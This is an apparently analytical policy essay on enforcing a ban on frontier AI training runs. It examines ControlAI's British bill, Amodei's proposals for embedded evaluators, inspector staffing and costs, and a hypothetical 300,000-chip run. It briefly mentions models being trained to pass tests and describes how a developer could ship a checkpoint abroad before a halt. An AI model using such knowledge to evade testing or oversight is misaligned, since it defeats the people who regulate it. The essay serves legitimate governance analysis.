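None of the four governments has put one body in charge of finding, examining and stopping large training runs. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted for Alex Sobel, is probably the most detailed published design for the powers such a body would need. It would give those powers to the home secretary rather than a new agency. The home secretary already oversees the police and the domestic intelligence service, MI5.

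### The powers in the British bill

Under section 12, the home secretary could designate any company that supplies or controls computing power as a regulated provider, starting with the largest. Each regulated provider would keep a register of its customers, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as the provider knows, what it is for. It would also regularly report its total capacity and each large customer's share. Any provider, regulated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of using its chips for an offence under the bill.

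The register has a gap for the largest developers. It lists the people a provider supplies with computing power, and a company that trains on its own chips arguably supplies nobody. The company's returns would show that it had 300,000 chips but not what it used them for.

Section 25 would let the home secretary send inspectors to any company with monitoring duties, or to any business premises where there are reasonable grounds to suspect illegal work on superintelligence or automated AI research. These "challenge inspections" would not require a warrant. Inspectors could copy records, demand explanations, and operate and test an AI system with the developer's technical help. They could also bar the developer from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, so that it couldn't train its next model to pass them. But the section would not let inspectors force their way in. If staff kept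 them out, they would have to rely on the police and on the penalty for obstruction, which is up to two years in prison.

The bill contains two kinds of stop order. Section 26 would let the home secretary issue a suspension notice to anyone who seemed to have broken the law, or seemed likely to, if continuing their activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice could stop an activity or the use of particular machines. Section 29 would let the home secretary issue an emergency direction to a developer that had broken no rule, if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level in a precursor skill such as hacking. The direction could last six months, and the home secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

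Oddly, the bill limits the emergency power more tightly than the ordinary one. An emergency direction must set out the evidence behind it and expire within six months. A suspension notice, the ordinary power, only has to state its grounds and can last for as long as the home secretary specifies in it. A minister who could use either would usually prefer the suspension notice.

Section 27 adds preservation notices, which would forbid a developer from deleting or altering evidence, but not from copying it. To prevent a developer from sending its last checkpoint abroad, officials would also have to forbid that in the suspension notice.

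After a conviction for one of the main offences, the court would have to confiscate everything relevant that the developer had used or produced, including partly trained models and all copies, and order it destroyed unless investigators needed it. This would deal thoroughly with leftover checkpoints, but the section also covers hardware. If an advanced chip costs about $30,000, a judge who applied the section literally to 300,000 chips would have to order the destruction of $9 billion worth of equipment, some of which might belong to a cloud company that had committed no crime.

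The bill leaves open who would do this work. Under section 31, the home secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority but would remain responsible and could still use the powers directly. AISI is the obvious source of testers, though it belongs to a different department. It could help without becoming an enforcer, because section 25 lets the home secretary bring in outside people to test a system.

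The bill also provides no money, and a private member's bill can't authorise significant new spending unless a minister proposes it. The whole act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the home secretary would have six months to set up a scheme for companies to report their own accidental breaches. For up to three months, a developer that committed an offence by accident would therefore have no protected way to report it.

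### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let frontier training continue under much closer supervision (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but several of his proposals would help enforce a ban.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules that would require a developer to complete a risk assessment whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for risks including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. The government could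 block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

That last power goes further than Anthropic's proposal in June, which asked Congress to create authority to block or delay deployments (Quartz, 2026). The proposal covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Two days after Anthropic published it, the Commerce Secretary's letter forced the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei now wants officials to follow a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that seems to refer to the letter.

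Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. A leading developer can evidently postpone a training run by two months, but Anthropic chose these dates itself and could change them.

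The embedded evaluators would fill the biggest gap in ControlAI's design. An inspector under section 25 arrives when somebody already has a reason to look, whereas an evaluator working inside the company with access to its systems could notice a new training run on its first day. Amodei says evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. To be useful to an enforcer, they would need access to records of chip use as well as to safety work, and a duty to report what they found. They would still not help against a company that hid that it was training frontier models at all.

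A legislature would also have to decide what happens if officials miss a deadline for evaluating a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticised a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under that rule, models could be released unevaluated if CAISI had too few staff to finish on time. If developers had to wait instead, they would have a reason to want more examiners. American drug companies could not sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration had finished reviewing it, so in 1992 they accepted fees to pay for more reviewers.

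### How many inspectors?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. In 2024 it had about 2,800 staff for 54 plant sites, or roughly 50 per site, though many of those staff license designs or oversee other uses of radioactive material. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has about 700 people for about 35 licensed sites, or 20 per site.

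The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, works with far fewer people, about 500 staff. Before the pandemic it inspected 241 industrial plants a year out of roughly 5,000. At that rate inspectors would visit the average plant once in 20 years, although they visit the most dangerous ones more often. Occasional visits suit chemical plants because inspectors can tell from the pipes and tanks what a plant can make. Permanent inspectors, as in the nuclear model, suit a data centre better because it can switch from answering questions to forbidden training in an afternoon.

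The best-known estimate for the EU comes from the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph reports recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Czech website AI Founders reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter. The EU would have to roughly quadruple the AI Office's safety unit. At IFP's American rate of $350,000 a person, 160 people would cost $56 million a year.

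Pour Demain estimated the staff needed for the AI Act, which does not require anyone to monitor data centres. A body enforcing a training ban in the United States would have to monitor them, so it would need more people. The estimate below assumes 50 sites large enough to need monitoring and a dozen developers.

| Work | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at 50 sites | 100 | Two per site, as at American nuclear plants |
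| Evaluators inside 12 developers | 60 | Five per developer (assumed) |
| Model testers | 100 | AISI's technical staff |
| Analysts of chip, power and cloud records | 50 | Assumed |
| Investigators and lawyers | 50 | Somewhat more than the AI Office's 34 in regulation and compliance |
| Management and support | 90 | A quarter of the rest |
| Total | 450 | |

At $350,000 each, these people would cost about $158 million a year. Another $50 million for computing and equipment would bring the total to just over $200 million, about 14 times CAISI's budget this year. Nine people per site may be too few. At the British nuclear regulator's ratio of staff to sites, the body would have 1,000 people and cost $350 million a year before computing. Even $350 million is only about a third of the price of one training run of 10^27 operations.

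A new body would find it harder to hire staff than to fund them. AISI, which had unusual freedom from civil service rules and £100 million to start with, took about 28 months to reach 200 staff. At that rate, a new body would need more than five years to reach 450. The AI Office started with €46.5 million and has found recruitment more difficult, and at least two of its staff left for AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. New staff can also end up doing other work. The European Business Review complained that the 80 extra staff promised for the AI Act in December 2023 seemed to be spread across the whole Office, including its work on international coordination and AI for social good.

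Most older inspectorates had existing staff or time to prepare before they began work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over an existing agency's staff when it opened in 1975, but did not begin posting resident inspectors until 1978. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission spent the next four years recruiting and training inspectors, who were visiting sites within weeks of the convention coming into force in April 1997. A government planning a ban on frontier training could also hire inspectors before the ban began, which would differ sharply from the three-month timetable in ControlAI's bill.

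Writing the detailed rules takes time too. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

### A suspected run at a site with 300,000 chips

Suppose each government has made it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations but has changed nothing else. A developer starts a run of 10^27 operations on 300,000 Blackwell chips, which draw about 640 megawatts. At 40% of their peak speed, they perform

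300,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 3 × 10^20 operations a second.

The run passes the legal limit in less than four days and finishes in about 39. On the tenth day, when it is a quarter done, an engineer tells the authorities. They have 29 days. (Britain is not known to have a site of anything like this size, so its case is the most hypothetical.)

| Question | United States | EU, site in France | Britain | China |
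|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would learn of the run? | FBI, from the engineer | AI Office, from the engineer or the developer's notice | Police or AISI, from the engineer | Police or local officials, from the engineer |
| Who could enter? | FBI, with a judge's warrant | French police | Police, with a judge's warrant | Police or state security, on their own authority |
| Who could examine the run? | CAISI and the national laboratories | AI Office and outside experts | AISI | CNCERT, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
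| Who could order a halt? | Perhaps a federal judge | A French judge; the AI Office could only block the sale | A High Court judge | Police, or party leaders |
| Who would check compliance? | Nobody assigned | Nobody assigned | Nobody assigned | Nobody assigned, though the state grid sees the power use |

Making the training run a crime solves much of the problem of getting into the building, because police everywhere can search for evidence of a crime. An engineer's sworn statement would probably get the FBI a warrant within a day or two. Chinese police can approve their own searches. In the EU, the power to search would come from France, and the AI Office would supply the experts.

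The engineer matters more than any of the institutions. Without a report from one, the American, British and Chinese authorities would know that the building existed and used a lot of electricity, but would have no particular reason to inspect it. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, which this site would do in about nine hours. Even an honest notice could therefore arrive when the run was more than a third finished, and a developer committing a crime would be unlikely to send one. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a whistleblower tool and can interview companies' staff. An engineer in France would therefore at least know whom to tell.

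This run would be fairly easy to judge because the law is based on the amount of computation used. Examiners would compare the job records with the number of chips and the electricity used, and any of the four systems could probably find enough people to do this. A ban based on what a model can do would be much slower to apply, because preparing and testing a checkpoint could easily take most of the 29 days unless somebody halted the run first.

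In America, the power to order a halt is less certain than the power to search. Agents can't carry away 300,000 chips as evidence, though they could secure the building and arrest the managers. Prosecutors might ask a judge for an injunction, but American judges are traditionally reluctant to issue one merely to stop a crime unless a statute allows it. A ban should therefore expressly allow a court or an agency to stop a training run. British courts are somewhat readier to grant the Attorney General an injunction against continuing crimes. Under Sobel's bill, the home secretary could issue a suspension notice the same day without an injunction.

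Officials would then have to act within the hour. A half-trained model with 2 trillion parameters, saved with everything needed to resume training, takes up about 28 terabytes. Staff could send it abroad in 37 minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. Inspectors would have to cut the site's outside connections before asking questions, and even then the developer might already have a copy elsewhere from the night before. Afterwards they could watch a power meter, which would show at once if 640 megawatts of chips started running again. If the site were allowed to keep serving ordinary customers, they would need someone on the premises to check each job.

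Inspection rules like those for chemical weapons would be too slow to enforce a ban on frontier AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach its border. In that time, the 300,000 chips could complete a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. No country is known to have requested such an inspection, so it is unclear whether even that timetable would hold.

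### Secret powers and the cost of a mistake

A minister who can halt a company's most valuable project by private notice could use that power against a political opponent or to help a rival company. This concern is reasonable given how the American government treated Anthropic this year. ControlAI's bill does little to address it, because the bill contains no special right of appeal against a notice. The developer could seek judicial review in the ordinary courts, but it might not know what evidence to challenge if inspectors had used their power to withhold the test results.

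Mistakes would also be expensive. If the chips rent for $3 an hour each, keeping 300,000 of them idle would cost about $22 million a day, or $300 million for two weeks.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who approves an intrusive surveillance warrant normally needs a judge's approval before it takes effect. In urgent cases the judge can decide afterwards, within three working days. The same rule for secret suspension notices would let officials stop a run immediately without leaving a minister's suspicion unchecked for months. Parliament could also add a time limit, compensation for developers who turn out to have obeyed the law, and a requirement to publish the notice once the danger has passed. A minister could still abuse the power, but would have to mislead a judge as well as the company to do so.

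When officials rely on secret test results, a security-cleared lawyer could examine the results on the developer's behalf, as already happens in some British national security cases.

### Expertise, pay and model secrets

Inspectors would have to learn about frontier training from the companies that do it, and could earn several times as much by working there. Relying on a company for expertise can weaken oversight of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

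Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each developer engage at least one independent evaluator to review its risk reports. It also calls for governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have funding and access. An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid findings the developer would dislike. A compulsory levy on developers would be better, with the government assigning the evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, which cannot withhold payment because they dislike a finding. If a dozen developers shared the $200 million, each would pay about $17 million a year.

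A levy could also fund higher salaries, but not the millions that AI companies offer. The body would have to accept that many inspectors would stay only a few years, and forbid them to inspect a recent employer or to join a company soon after inspecting it. A successful ban would make it easier to recruit and keep staff. If nobody were allowed to train a more advanced model, inspectors' knowledge would go out of date more slowly and companies would have less reason to outbid the government for the same people.

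Developers also worry about theft. Anthropic warns that well-resourced states, among others, would want to steal model parameters, and a government office holding copies of every frontier model would be a better target than any one developer. Section 37 of ControlAI's bill limits what officials may do with confidential information but sets no penalty of its own for an inspector who leaks it.

For most purposes, inspectors wouldn't need a copy of the model. They could test it on the developer's machines and leave with only the results. To enforce a compute limit, they could often use job records instead. Chemical weapons inspections allow a similar compromise called managed access, under which a company may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers if it addresses the inspectors' concerns some other way. AI inspectors could hardly accept logged-off computers, but they could agree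 to read the records on a screen in the building. If officials needed to preserve a checkpoint as evidence, they could seal it on site under two keys, one held by the developer and one by a court.

### Who would the body answer to?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the AI industry decide how it is regulated. Writing about an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A leading company can gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. That is a good reason to check whether Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, though a power to block training could hurt the leader most. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

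A regulator can be captured even if no company writes the law. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics thought it neglected safety, so Congress split it up in 1974. The US and Chinese agencies most involved with AI have the same double role today. The Home Office is not responsible for promoting British technology, which makes it a less strange choice for enforcement, but its ministers still belong to a government that wants AI companies to invest.

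The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Evaluators embedded at an AI company would probably need to move much sooner, because they would so often meet people who might later hire them.

A captured body can also fail to act. An early draft of this year's revision of the AI Act would have obliged the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, governments made this optional in the next draft. Every enforcement power in ControlAI's bill is also optional, so a home secretary who disliked the law could leave them all unused. Forcing officials to halt every suspicious run would go too far, because suspicions are often wrong. But Parliament could require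 them to investigate such runs, and to explain in writing to a judge or a committee of MPs whenever they decided not to stop a run their own inspectors had found illegal.
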